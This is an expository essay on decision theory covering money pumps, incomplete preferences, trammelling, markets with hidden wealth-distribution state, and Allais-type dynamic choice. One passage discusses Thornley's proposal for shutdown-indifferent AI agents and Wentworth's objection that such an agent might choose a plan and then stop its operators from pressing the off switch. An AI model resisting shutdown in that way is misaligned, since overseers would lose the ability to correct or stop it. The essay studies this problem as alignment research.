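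Rabinowicz used a similar case to question whether every irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. Suppose someone is undecided between two complete rankings, one with B above A above A⁻ and the other with A above A⁻ above B. The first ranking supports trading A for B, and the second supports trading B for A⁻. Each trade seems permissible by itself, but making both is clearly a mistake, because both rankings put A above A⁻. Gustafsson replies that if only the series is irrational, its irrationality can never guide the agent away from completing it.

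That is a good reply to a bare ban on certain series of choices, but Thornley's rule gives the agent a test to apply at the second offer, and A⁻ fails it. Gustafsson notes that forbidding the last choice because it would complete an irrational series is consistent with his claim, since the series then contains an irrational choice. To reject Thornley's rule, he has to appeal to separability again and insist that the first trade cannot make any difference to the second.

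Thornley thinks an agent with incomplete preferences has good reasons to follow the rule anyway. By following it, the agent never has to change its preferences or act against them, and nobody can exploit its incomplete preferences with a money pump. He was arguing against AI researchers who had used money pumps to predict that advanced agents will maximise expected utility. Whether rationality requires an agent to remember what it gave up does not matter much for that prediction. If agents can protect themselves this easily, the threat of exploitation gives them little reason to complete their preferences.

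### Choosing among whole plans

To take every sure gain, an agent has to compare more than its immediate options. Foresight did not help the status-quo agent in the sweetening sequence, because the agent compared A only with what it would end up holding after taking B. An agent that compares whole plans can see that taking B and then A⁺ is better than keeping A.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) generalises this into a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. A plan states what the agent will do at every choice it might face. At any point, a plan is acceptable if it passes two tests.

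1. The agent does not prefer any other plan that is still open to it.
2. The agent did not, at any earlier point, prefer another plan that was open to it then.

The agent may follow any acceptable plan. The second test serves the same purpose as Thornley's set G, but it covers everything the agent could have reached, including things nobody had yet offered it.

| Rule | Possible results of the souring sequence | Possible results of the sweetening sequence |
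|---|---|---|
| Status-quo rule | A | A |
| Thornley's rule, without foresight | A or B | A, B or A⁺ |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | B or A⁺ |

Only the agent in the last row is certain to avoid both the sure loss and the missed sure gain. It does not always collect the penny, because it may end up with B, but it has no preference between B and A⁺.

The first test is a simplified form of Strong Maximality, a rule that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* for agents whose preferences may be intransitive as well as incomplete. The agent first eliminates every option it likes less than another, then every option it considers equal to an eliminated one. Bradley requires only Suzumura consistency, which means that if each option in a cycle is at least as preferred as the next, none of those preferences is strict. He shows that at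 least one option always survives if and only if the agent's preferences meet this condition. If preferences are transitive, the second step removes nothing new, because anything preferred to one of two equal options is also preferred to the other.

Petersen's easiest result to prove is about a naive agent, which makes a new plan at every choice. The problem has no chance events, so each plan leads to a single outcome. The result applies when the number of outcomes is finite, the agent's preferences are transitive and it knows the whole decision tree.

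1. At the start, there is at least one outcome to which the agent prefers no other, since its preferences contain no cycles. The agent picks such an outcome, x, and takes the first step towards it.
2. At the next choice, x is still available. The agent prefers nothing in the whole tree to x, so x still passes both tests. The agent therefore always has at least one acceptable plan.
3. The agent might switch to another outcome, y. To pass both tests, y must not rank below anything that is available now or was available earlier. Every outcome was available at the start, so the agent prefers nothing in the whole tree to y either.
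4. The same reasoning applies to every later choice, so the agent ends with an outcome to which it prefers nothing else in the tree.

This agent can switch between acceptable plans as often as it likes without incurring a sure loss or missing a sure gain. The first test also ensures that it never acts against its preferences.

When there are chance events, each plan leads to a lottery, and the agent compares plans by comparing their lotteries. Petersen assumes that the agent's probabilities are precise, although its preferences have gaps. His results depend on how the agent plans.

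| Agent | Without chance events | With chance events |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Ends with an outcome it ranks below no other in the tree | Whatever it does was part of a plan acceptable at the start, provided the probability of an event does not depend on what it plans to do afterwards |
| Sophisticated | The same | Follows one of the best plans that it can rely on itself to carry out, without that condition |
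| Resolute | The same | Follows the acceptable plan it chose at the start |

The condition on naive agents fails when somebody acts on a prediction of what the agent will do. In one puzzle, a predictor fills a large transparent box with money only if they expect the agent to take that box and leave a smaller one behind. Planning to leave the smaller box makes the large one more likely to be full. But once a naive agent sees the money, it will want both boxes. This problem also affects agents with complete preferences, so it does not come from having gaps.

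The sophisticated agent needs the second test. When backward induction reaches a choice that the agent's preferences do not settle, Petersen has the agent work out the rest of the problem separately for each possibility and compare the results. He shows that the agent can still miss sure gains this way if it uses only Strong Maximality, because backward induction compares options locally. An option can look acceptable among those that remain, as A⁻ does next to B, but be worse than another option elsewhere in the tree. The resolute agent is the easiest case because it picks an acceptable plan at the start and never reconsiders. Petersen omits the formal proof for this case.

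Petersen's later paper, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, characterises the most permissive rule of this kind for an agent whose preferences are incomplete but transitive. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, lists the paper as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

### Does the agent end up with complete preferences?

Each choice can restrict the later choices of an agent that follows one of these rules. Once it has traded A for B, it can no longer trade B for A⁻, although it still does not prefer B to A⁻. Similarly, each bet that Elga's bettor refused narrowed its range of probabilities. If enough of these restrictions build up, the agent might behave exactly as if its preferences were complete, with the missing preferences determined by the choices it happened to make earlier. Petersen calls this "trammelling".

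He takes the worry seriously partly because his work grew out of Thornley's proposal for AI agents that do not resist shutdown. An agent with complete preferences over possible futures would prefer some futures to others in which it shuts down at a different time, which could give it a reason to interfere with its off switch. Thornley wants agents to have a gap between any two futures of different lengths, but to prefer some futures to others of the same length. In the 2025 version of the proposal, Thornley calls this condition POST, for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. He argues that POST and some further conditions would lead an agent to ignore the probabilities of shutting down at different times when deciding what to do. The proposal would fail if avoiding exploitation gradually closed the gaps.

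Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs when the agent knows the decision tree. He distinguishes between what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what it actually does. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water might set off towards the hay. We can predict where it will end up, but that does not mean it prefers hay, because it picked a plan arbitrarily and is carrying it out. The same is true of an agent that refuses A⁻ after trading A for B. When it made its plan, it could have aimed for either A or B, but A⁻ was never acceptable.

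This argument does not cover options that the agent never considered. Suppose it expects only one choice, between A and B, and takes B. Then someone unexpectedly offers A⁻ for B. Petersen extends his rule so that the agent never picks an option if it knew it could have had a better one. It must therefore keep B, even though it has a gap between B and A⁻. He accepts that this is trammelling. If the unexpected offer had instead been another choice between A and B, the agent could still have picked either.

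Petersen proves that, under certain assumptions, the agent always keeps some freedom of choice. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. Each option might be a pizza plus some amount of money, with pepperoni pizzas in one class and mushroom pizzas in another. However many unexpected offers the agent meets, it can still choose freely between the best pepperoni option and the best mushroom option, because nothing it has given up ranks above either.

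This guarantee is rather weak. With two classes of a thousand options each, there are a million pairs that the agent does not rank, and the theorem guarantees its freedom in only one of them. The theorem also does not apply to Wentworth's original pizza agent, whose options do not fall into such classes. The agent can compare plain cheese with both pepperoni and mushroom, but it cannot compare pepperoni with mushroom.

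In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objects to the argument about known trees. He says the agent chooses a plan at the beginning and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On this view, the agent still completes its preferences, but does so at the first step. The fact that several plans were permissible before the choice does not help with shutdown, which depends on what the agent does afterwards. It might choose a plan in which nobody presses the off switch, and then stop its operators from pressing it.

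Petersen replies that a choice does not reveal a preference, because an agent that picks B from A, A⁺ and B may pick A⁺ when it faces the same options again. He agrees that gaps alone would not make an agent safe to shut down, and says that Thornley's further conditions have to govern what it does. The gaps are there so that the agent does not mind shifting probability from one shutdown time to another. Whether it minds depends on what it finds acceptable before it chooses.

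Wentworth is right about any single run through a known tree without chance events. The agent ends with an outcome that it ranks below no other, and we can always put such an outcome at the top of a complete ranking without contradicting any of the agent's strict preferences. An observer who saw only that run could not tell that the agent had gaps in its preferences. But the observer might be able to tell by starting the same agent again with a penny added to A, making A⁺. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would always choose A⁺ over B, whereas this agent might still choose B. Whether that difference matters depends on whether we want to predict the agent's next step or to know how it would have responded to a different problem.

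Wentworth and David Lorell had also argued, in *Why Not Subagents?*, that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make agreements that complete those preferences. One reply to that post is that it covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a veto rule without foresight.

### When the agent does not know what is coming

Real agents rarely know the whole decision tree. They can still avoid sure losses by following Thornley's rule, which protects them against any series of trades, expected or not. But they may miss sure gains. For example, an agent that doesn't know that A⁺ will become available may keep A and miss the penny.

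Thornley answers that an agent that knows about A⁺ can plan to get it, and that for an agent that doesn't, missing the penny is like failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. The agent never learns of its mistake, so it gets no reason from it to complete its preferences. Petersen adds that agents with complete preferences also miss gains they don't know about. For example, an agent that is indifferent between A and B might also keep A.

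In an intermediate case, the agent knows the odds of each offer but not which one it will get. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent will receive A and may trade it for B⁺, a mushroom pizza with a penny added. If it lands tails, the agent will receive B and may trade it for A⁺. The agent has no preference between A and B⁺ or between B and A⁺.

| Plan | Result if heads | Result if tails |
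|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | A | B |
| Accept both trades | B⁺ | A⁺ |
| Accept only if heads | B⁺ | B |
| Accept only if tails | A | A⁺ |

Refusing both trades gives the agent an even chance of a pepperoni or a mushroom pizza. Accepting both gives it the same chances plus a penny, so refusing both is clearly worse. But whichever way the coin lands, the agent faces only one trade, between two options it does not rank. Thornley's rule does not prevent it from refusing that trade, because it has not given up any option by then.

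Under Petersen's rule, the first plan is unacceptable before the toss and the other three are acceptable. An agent that picks one of those three and sticks to it therefore avoids the first plan. But a naive agent plans again after the toss. It may refuse the trade if the coin lands heads, because refusing then was part of the fourth plan, and it may also refuse if the coin lands tails, because refusing then was part of the third. Either choice fits a plan that was acceptable at the start, as Petersen's result guarantees, but an agent disposed to refuse in both cases is in effect following the first plan. To avoid this, it has to remember which plan it chose as well as which options it gave up.

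The agent can follow that plan without ever acting against its preferences, but by choosing one of the three acceptable plans, it behaves as if it had decided roughly how A and B compare, at least for this problem. Someone who valued the two pizzas equally would accept both trades. Someone who preferred B even to A⁺ would accept only if the coin landed heads, and someone who preferred A even to B⁺ would accept only if it landed tails. No complete ranking fits refusing both trades, since that would mean ranking A at least as high as B⁺ and B at least as high as A⁺. The more possible trades the agent has to plan for, the more comparisons of this kind it may have to settle in advance.

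## Markets: the distribution of wealth as hidden state

A market can have internal state even if nobody in it remembers anything, because its choices depend on who owns what. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth says he first became interested in incomplete preferences when he asked what utility function the world's financial markets maximise. If nobody can exploit a market, and anything that nobody can exploit maximises a utility function, then such a function should exist.

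*Why Subagents?* argues that, in general, no utility function over a market's total goods predicts which trades the market will make, even though every trader in the model maximises utility and nobody can drain the market of its goods. The traders can divide the same total in many ways, and the market's trades depend on the division, which someone who sees only the total can't determine.

### The same goods and opposite choices

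Suppose a market has two members, Alice and Bob, who own 60 peppers and 60 mushrooms between them. Their utilities for owning p peppers and m mushrooms are:

- Alice: ln p + 0.5 ln m
- Bob: 0.5 ln p + ln m

Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. Because the utilities are logarithmic, each extra pepper or mushroom matters less than the one before. Apart from their scale, these functions come from *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), in which the AI researcher Nate Soares reconstructs a conversation with Wentworth. (Soares's own figures give Alice the mix of goods that suits Bob, and the other way round.)

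Someone outside the market offers one pepper for one mushroom. If Alice owns nearly everything, the decision is hers. Accepting would give her 61 peppers and 59 mushrooms, and her utility would change by

ln(61/60) + 0.5 ln(59/60) ≈ 0.0165 − 0.0084 ≈ +0.008

so she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, the same trade would change his utility by

0.5 ln(61/60) + ln(59/60) ≈ 0.0083 − 0.0168 ≈ −0.009

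so he refuses. He would make the reverse trade, giving up a pepper for a mushroom, because that would raise his utility by 0.008.

If both own a substantial share, we need a rule for when the market trades with outsiders. In Wentworth's model, it makes a trade if the members can divide the resulting goods among themselves so that nobody is worse off. Before any outsider arrives, Alice and Bob trade with each other until a pepper is worth the same number of mushrooms to both. A pepper is worth 2m/p mushrooms to Alice and m/(2p) to Bob. If they are equally rich, Alice has 40 peppers and 20 mushrooms, Bob has 20 peppers and 40 mushrooms, and a pepper is worth one mushroom to each.

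| Who owns the 60 peppers and 60 mushrooms | Worth of a pepper | Giving up a mushroom to get a pepper | Giving up a pepper to get a mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, nearly all | 2 mushrooms | Accept | Refuse |
| Bob, nearly all | ½ mushroom | Refuse | Accept |
| Both, equally | 1 mushroom | Refuse | Refuse |

No utility function over the totals can fit both rows, because the first requires 61 peppers and 59 mushrooms to rank above 60 of each, and the second requires them to rank below.

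Under the formal definition of an agent with state, the market's state is the current division of its goods. Alice would block a move from the first row to the second, because she would have to give away nearly everything she owns, and Bob would block the reverse. Wentworth therefore says that a market has no preference between two distributions of wealth. It keeps the one it has, like the committee in which every member has a veto.

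History can determine which row the market is in. Suppose Alice and Bob start out equally rich, but Alice is 99% sure that it will rain tomorrow and Bob is 99% sure that it won't. Each will bet most of what they own. Once they have made every bet they both want, Alice will have about 59.7 peppers and 58.8 mushrooms if it rains, and Bob will have about 58.8 peppers and 59.7 mushrooms if it doesn't. Whether the market accepts the outsider's pepper the day after will depend on whether it rained, even though the weather doesn't change the total goods or what either of them likes to eat.

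### Why nobody can pump the market

An allocation of goods is efficient if no other way of dividing the same goods would make one member better off without making another worse off. Suppose the market starts with an efficient allocation and its members always want more of both goods. If each outside trade, together with any swaps among the members, leaves nobody worse off, the market cannot end up with less of both goods.

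1. No trade leaves anyone worse off, so by transitivity nobody ends up worse off than they were at the start.
2. Suppose the market nevertheless ends up with fewer peppers and fewer mushrooms.
3. At the start, the members could have given each person exactly what that person has at the end, with some peppers and mushrooms left over.
4. They could have given the leftovers to Alice. She would then have been better off than she actually was at the start, and Bob would have been no worse off.
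5. The starting allocation was therefore not efficient, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument holds for any exploiter and any number of trades. Alice and Bob only need to know what they own now and refuse any trade that would leave them worse off. They don't need to keep a record of past trades.

The assumption about the starting point is essential. Suppose Alice has 20 peppers and 40 mushrooms, Bob has 40 peppers and 20 mushrooms, and they have never met. A middleman gives Alice 12 peppers for 24 mushrooms, and gives Bob 12 mushrooms for 24 peppers. Each gains about 0.012 in utility, but the middleman keeps 12 peppers and 12 mushrooms, leaving only 48 of each in the market.

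This is better called a missed sure gain than a successful pump, because neither member has suffered a loss. It is a pump only if we look at the totals alone. If Alice and Bob had met, they could have swapped 20 mushrooms for 20 peppers, and both would have done much better than they did with the middleman.

Plenty of real markets leave room for middlemen, because buyers and sellers can't always find each other, trading costs money, and nobody sells insurance against every risk. Wentworth treats financial markets as the prime example of something inexploitable, but the proof supports this only to the extent that traders have already made all the exchanges that would benefit them. (Economists also call a market efficient when its prices already reflect the available information, so that traders can't easily beat it. That is a different property, and it would not by itself make the proof work.)

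The proof also assumes that goods change hands only when everyone involved agrees. Suppose Alice owns nearly everything and trades a mushroom to an outsider for a pepper, which leaves the market with 61 peppers and 59 mushrooms. She then loses a lawsuit, and the court awards nearly all her goods to Bob. A pepper is worth slightly less than half a mushroom to him, so he sells one to the same outsider for half a mushroom. The market now has 60 peppers again but only 59.5 mushrooms.

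An observer who sees only the totals would think that a single agent had given up half a mushroom and otherwise ended up where it started. This doesn't contradict the proof, because Alice is far worse off than when she started. But the market is safe from outsiders only as long as its members can't lose wealth without agreeing to it.

### Two refused trades and a missed gain

The proof doesn't guarantee that the market will take every gain. Soares's dialogue includes a pair of offers that specify who pays and who receives.

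| | Alice's peppers | Bob's mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | −1 | +2 |
| Second offer | +3 | −2 |
| Both offers | +2 | 0 |

Alice refuses the first offer because she would lose a pepper, and Bob refuses the second because he would lose two mushrooms. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have lost nothing. The market has missed a sure gain without suffering a sure loss, as Elga's cautious bettor did by refusing two bets that together guaranteed $5.

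The market misses this gain only because Alice and Bob cannot compensate each other. If they could, they would want the first offer whenever a pepper was worth less than two mushrooms, and the second whenever it was worth more than two-thirds of a mushroom. At least one of these conditions holds at any price, so they would not refuse both.

The dialogue also presents the demand for sure gains as a general principle. A system that won't give up one mushroom for one pepper should be willing to give up one pepper for two mushrooms, because making both trades would gain it a mushroom. A reader objects in the comments that this needs further assumptions, since someone who has no mushrooms and no use for them can't make the first trade and has no reason to make the second. The objection is correct, but it doesn't justify the market's refusal of the pair of offers in the table, because Alice and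 Bob have both goods, want more of both, and could have accepted both offers.

### When one consumer can stand in for a market

Economists call a single consumer whose choices match those of a whole market a representative agent. The basic result about when one exists comes from the economist W. M. Gorman, who published it in 1953. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, state his requirement as a formula. Let Dᵢ(q, yᵢ) be what person i buys at prices q with income yᵢ. A representative agent needs a single demand function D such that

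D(q, Σ yᵢ) = Σ Dᵢ(q, yᵢ)

for every way of dividing the total income. In other words, what the market buys can depend on prices and on total income, but not on who has the income.

Gorman's condition is about Engel curves, which show how much of a good someone buys at each level of income when prices are fixed. According to Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015), a representative agent of this kind exists if and only if everyone's Engel curves are straight lines with a common slope. The reason is that moving a dollar from one person to another must leave total purchases unchanged, so the second person must buy exactly what the first stops buying. This has to hold for every pair of people at every level of income, so everyone must always spend an extra dollar in the same way.

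Alice and Bob fail this test even though their preferences are very simple. Alice spends two-thirds of any income on peppers and Bob spends one-third, so their Engel curves are straight lines with different slopes. If $3 moves from Alice to Bob, she spends $2 less on peppers and he spends $1 more, so total spending on peppers falls by $1.

In 1961 Gorman worked out which preferences make a market's total demand independent of how wealth is distributed. According to Jackson and Yariv, there are essentially two possibilities. Either everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions whether rich or poor, or everyone spends any extra income on the same single good, so their other purchases don't depend on income. Cherchye and colleagues call these conditions very demanding. Real markets are unlikely to meet them exactly, because rich and poor people spend an extra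 dollar differently.

Without such restrictions, a group can behave quite unlike a person. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) explains a series of results by Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu. They showed that if every consumer has ordinary, consistent preferences, we can infer very little about total demand beyond the facts that it changes smoothly with prices, people spend what they have, and only relative prices matter. A group of consistent people may still choose x when it could have had y, and later choose y when it could have had x.

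### A representative whom nobody would elect

Kirman also describes a case in which people have different tastes but a representative agent still exists. Each person must divide their spending in fixed proportions, as Alice and Bob do, and each person's share of total income must never change. If Alice and Bob always receive half the income each, together they spend half of the total on peppers and half on mushrooms. A single consumer, Carol, with the utility function ln p + ln m would do the same.

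Carol buys exactly what Alice and Bob buy, but she doesn't always agree with them about trades. Suppose she owns 60 peppers and 60 mushrooms, and someone offers her 100 peppers for 36 mushrooms. Her utility rises whenever the product of the two quantities rises. The trade would raise that product from 60 × 60 = 3,600 to 160 × 24 = 3,840, so she accepts.

Now suppose Alice and Bob own the 60 peppers and 60 mushrooms in equal shares, and receive the same offer. With 160 peppers, they would need at least 25 mushrooms for neither to be worse off. Alice would take 80 peppers and 5 mushrooms, and Bob would take 80 peppers and 20 mushrooms, leaving each exactly as well off as before. The trade would leave them only 24 mushrooms, so they refuse it. If they accepted anyway and continued to share their wealth equally, Alice would gain and Bob would lose.

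In the original example, an outsider could have worked out who was rich from the price of a pepper. Wentworth makes the stronger claim that markets can differ internally even when their prices are the same. If Alice, Bob and Carol all belong to one market, a pepper is worth one mushroom whether Carol owns nearly everything or Alice and Bob do. The totals are also the same, yet the market accepts the 100 peppers in one case and refuses them in the other.

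The representative can disagree with people even more sharply than Carol does. Kirman reports a numerical example, constructed by Michael Jerison in 1984, in which two people have fixed shares of income. Their representative prefers one situation, though both people prefer another. Kirman concludes that economists should not use a representative's preferences to decide which policy is better for the people it represents. He adds that a policy often redistributes income, so a representative that matched the market before the change may not match it afterwards.

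Jackson and Yariv set a stricter standard. Their representative must have the same type of utility function as everyone else and must value the average bundle of goods exactly as much as people, on average, value their own bundles. They prove that this requires utility to rise in a straight line with the quantity of each good, which rules out logarithmic utilities such as Alice's and Bob's. With a logarithmic utility, an extra pepper matters more to someone who has two than to someone who has fifty, and a representative who looks only at the average can't take that into account.

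### How much does the distribution matter?

One way to save the representative agent is to let it depend on the distribution of income. Muellbauer (1976), in *Community Preferences and the Representative Consumer*, allows people to have different tastes and curved Engel curves. Market behaviour then has to match that of a consumer at some representative level of income, which may depend on how income is distributed. This makes a representative much easier to find, but the description of the market must again include its hidden state, the distribution of income.

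The economist John Cochrane gives a better reason not to worry in *New York Times on HANK, and questions* (2023). He points to a theorem that if people can insure themselves against every risk, the economy as a whole behaves as if it had a single consumer, however much their tastes differ. If Alice and Bob agree on the odds of every event and insure each other fully, neither gets richer at the other's expense, so the hidden state stops changing. The market then maximises a utility function, which depends on who was rich at the beginning. If Alice owned nearly everything, it is close to hers, and if they were equally rich, it is Carol's. When Alice and Bob disagree about the odds, as they did about the rain, they will bet, and the state will change again.

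Cochrane accepts that people can't insure against every risk. Workers, for example, can't fully insure against losing their jobs. In that case, he says, there is still a representative agent, "but it cares about distributions." He doubts that this makes much difference to total output. He cites an estimate by David Berger, Luigi Bocola and a colleague that imperfect risk sharing accounts for only 7% of the volatility of US output on average. The effect can be much larger when interest rates are close to zero, and it explains about a quarter of the fall in output between 2007 and 2009.

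Others have found it harder to replace a varied population with one household. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, modelled an economy in which people can't fully insure themselves or freely vary their working hours. They then tried to explain its total employment, consumption and wages as the choices of a single household. This worked only if the household's preferences changed over time or violated the usual assumption that each extra unit of a good matters less than the last. We should expect unstable preferences if we treat a market as one agent and ignore changes in who owns what.

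These findings are compatible, because a single utility function can predict total output fairly well and still get particular choices wrong. Wentworth's argument requires only that no such function fits exactly. But the 7% estimate suggests that an observer might watch an economy's totals for years before noticing that it isn't a single agent.

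## Risk already borne, and the independence axiom

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather flip a coin for it than give it to either child outright. She flips the coin and one child wins. The loser could argue that she should flip again, since she prefers a coin flip to giving either child the treat outright. She refuses, because both children have already had their chance.

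No utility function over who gets the treat can represent her preferences. If the utility is 1 whichever child gets it, a coin flip between them also has an expected utility of 1, so she should be indifferent to the flip. She also violates separability, because after the flip she has the same options as before (give the treat to either child or flip again) but chooses differently.

Her state is her memory of the flip, and it protects her from a simple money pump. A mother with the same preferences who forgot each flip would always want another. She would keep paying someone who charged her a penny a flip, and neither child would ever get the treat.

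### The sure million

Similar preferences are common when only money is at stake. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. We can get the second pair of options from the first by replacing an 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing in both, so holding both preferences violates independence.

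Howard Raiffa turned this into a two-stage problem in 1968, according to Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and the agent draws one at random. Suppose it gets nothing if the ball is orange. If the ball is white, it chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, planning to take the million gives the agent an 11% chance of $1 million, and planning to gamble gives it a 10% chance of $5 million.

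Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 1.15. Suppose the agent values a chance p of a prize at w(p) times the prize's utility, where w(p) = p/(2 − p), so it gives every uncertain prize less weight than its probability.

| | Value of the million | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | w(0.11) × 1 = 0.0582 | w(0.10) × 1.15 = 0.0605 |
| After a white ball | w(1) × 1 = 1 | w(10/11) × 1.15 = 0.958 |

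The agent prefers the gamble before the draw but the million after it. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would prefer the gamble both times, since its expected utility is 0.115 against 0.11 before the draw and 1.045 against 1 after it. This agent changes its mind because its weight on the prize falls by a sixth when the chance of winning drops from certainty to 10/11, but by less than a tenth when the chance drops from 11% to 10%.

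An exploiter can profit from the change if the agent is stateless and judges each offer in isolation. Suppose the agent starts with the right to $1 million if it draws a white ball. Each trade carries a small fee, which lowers the agent's utility by 0.001 whatever happens.

1. Before the draw, the exploiter offers the gamble in place of the million. The gamble is better by 0.0023, so the agent pays.
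2. If the ball is white, the exploiter offers the million back. It is now better by 0.042, so the agent pays again.

| | Orange ball | White ball |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that refuses both trades | Nothing | $1 million |
| Agent that accepts both trades | Nothing, less one fee | $1 million, less two fees |

The agent would have done better in either case by choosing the million at the start and keeping it.

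A sophisticated agent would foresee the second trade and refuse the first, but it can lose in another way. Thoma (2018) shows this in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* with an agent called Frieda. Before the draw, Frieda prefers the gamble, but she knows that she will take the million if she draws a white ball. She therefore pays a small fee to bind herself to the gamble, although she could have kept the fee and chosen the gamble later. Whichever ball she draws, she has lost a fee she didn't need to pay.

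### Machina's remedy

Machina thinks these agents go wrong by treating what remains of a problem as the whole problem. In his view, someone with such preferences regards a past risk as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but still relevant. The agent should therefore value its remaining options together with the risks it has already run.

Lotito expresses this in a formula. Let V be the value the agent gives to a complete lottery. After a white ball, it values an option Z at

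V($0 with probability 0.89; Z with probability 0.11)

This is what Z was worth before the draw. The agent again compares 0.0605 for the gamble with 0.0582 for the million, so it keeps the gamble and refuses to pay for the million. It also has no reason to commit itself to the gamble in advance, because it can rely on itself to gamble.

Under the formal definition, the agent's state is a record of what it could have won on branches that are now closed, and how likely each was. In the urn problem, the agent needs to remember only r, the chance it had of reaching the choice, because every other branch pays nothing. The million is worth w(r) and the gamble is worth 1.15 × w(10r/11). Both equal 0.5 when r is two-thirds. The agent takes the million if r is higher than that and gambles if r is lower.

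The remedy works in any decision tree that the agent knows in advance.

1. At the start, the agent picks a plan P that it values at least as highly as any other.
2. At a later choice, it considers each way of continuing together with its past risks and with what P tells it to do on the closed branches. It is therefore comparing complete plans, using the same V as before.
3. If it now preferred some other continuation, it would also have preferred the corresponding complete plan at the start, which contradicts step 1. It therefore has no reason to abandon P.
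4. If V always favours a plan that pays more in every case, no available plan would certainly have paid more than P.

The agent therefore avoids sure losses and doesn't miss sure gains. But step 2 requires it to know what it would have done on the closed branches, which is difficult if an offer comes as a surprise.

Suppose the mother intends to give the treat to her older child. A stranger tosses a coin in front of her and then offers, for a penny, to let her give it to the younger child instead. If the coin lands heads, she may reason that the older child would have got the treat on tails, so switching now would make the choice between the children a fair toss, which is worth a penny to her. But if she would reason the same way on tails, the younger child gets the treat for certain and she is a penny poorer, which she likes less than giving it to the older child for free. As with the coin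 that hid a statement on one side, a record of what has happened does not protect her.

### Hammond's argument

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond argued that an agent must maximise expected utility to choose consistently over time. Lotito reconstructs the part of the argument about independence as having three premises.

- *Reduction*: the agent values a plan only by the lottery over final outcomes that the plan produces.
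- *Dynamic consistency*: the agent carries out the plan it preferred at the start.
- *Separability*: at any choice, the agent does what it would do if the problem began there.

Hammond and Machina both call the last premise consequentialism, but it has little to do with the ethical theory of that name.

Suppose the agent prefers lottery A to lottery B. With probability p it will choose between them, and otherwise it will get Q.

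1. By separability, the agent will choose A if it reaches the choice, as it would if nothing had come before.
2. By dynamic consistency, it must therefore have preferred the plan to choose A.
3. By reduction, that plan is just a lottery with probability p of A and 1 − p of Q. The agent must prefer this to the same lottery with B in place of A.

This is the independence axiom. If the agent's preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives it a utility function. (Hammond thought his principles also supported completeness and transitivity.)

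Anyone with Allais's preferences has to give up at least one premise. Lotito works out which one each kind of agent gives up.

| Agent | Plan before the draw | Choice after a white ball | Premise it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Gamble | Million | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Million | Million | Reduction |
| Machina's | Gamble | Gamble | Separability |

The sophisticated agent violates reduction because it would choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million in a single choice, but chooses the 11% chance of $1 million when the same lotteries come in two stages.

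Machina replies that separability over time is just a version of the separability that people with Allais's preferences already reject. He is right, so Hammond's argument cannot persuade them to accept independence unless they have some other reason to ignore past risks. The argument does show that they cannot keep all three premises.

Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, look for agents that can keep both dynamic consistency and separability in a particular decision tree without maximising expected utility. They do not assume that the order of events is irrelevant. An agent that follows the maximin rule qualifies if its initial set of probabilities contains every combination of those it might use at the separate stages. This condition can be demanding. In the case of the coin with a statement on one side, the agent's initial probabilities for heads would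 have to range from 0 to 1, even though it knows that the coin is fair. According to Sarin and Wakker, agents that weight probabilities, like the one with the urn, are more restricted and can depart from expected utility theory in at most one stage.

### McClennen's defence of resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen also gives up separability, and his resolute agent makes the same choices as Machina's. In Lotito's account, McClennen asks what an agent would lose in practice by violating independence. The objection was that such an agent would either abandon its plans or pay to bind itself to them. A resolute agent does neither, because it carries out its plan to gamble, so McClennen sees no practical reason for it to change its preferences.

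The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld defends the sophisticated agent instead. He says Frieda did not really pay for something she could have had for free, because she would never have chosen the gamble after drawing a white ball. Thoma replies that Frieda lacks this option only because she insists on following her latest preference, and whether she should do so is the point in dispute.

Resoluteness applies more widely than Machina's remedy. In an example Hammond published in 1976, a person would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become an addict. Once they have started, they will prefer to continue. A myopic person becomes an addict, a sophisticated one never starts, and a resolute one starts and then stops. Machina's remedy would not help because the person's preferences have changed and there is no past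 risk to take into account. Resoluteness would help if the person could manage it, but they would have to act against their current preferences about outcomes. That is much harder to defend than taking a gamble one planned to take.

### A weaker condition

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, accept that past risks may matter, but only if they have changed what the agent can get. If the agent's favourite lottery at the start is still available later, and there are no new alternatives, Gul and Lantto require that the agent still be willing to choose it. The agent cannot be disappointed, because it can still have what it most wanted, or elated, because it has gained no new options.

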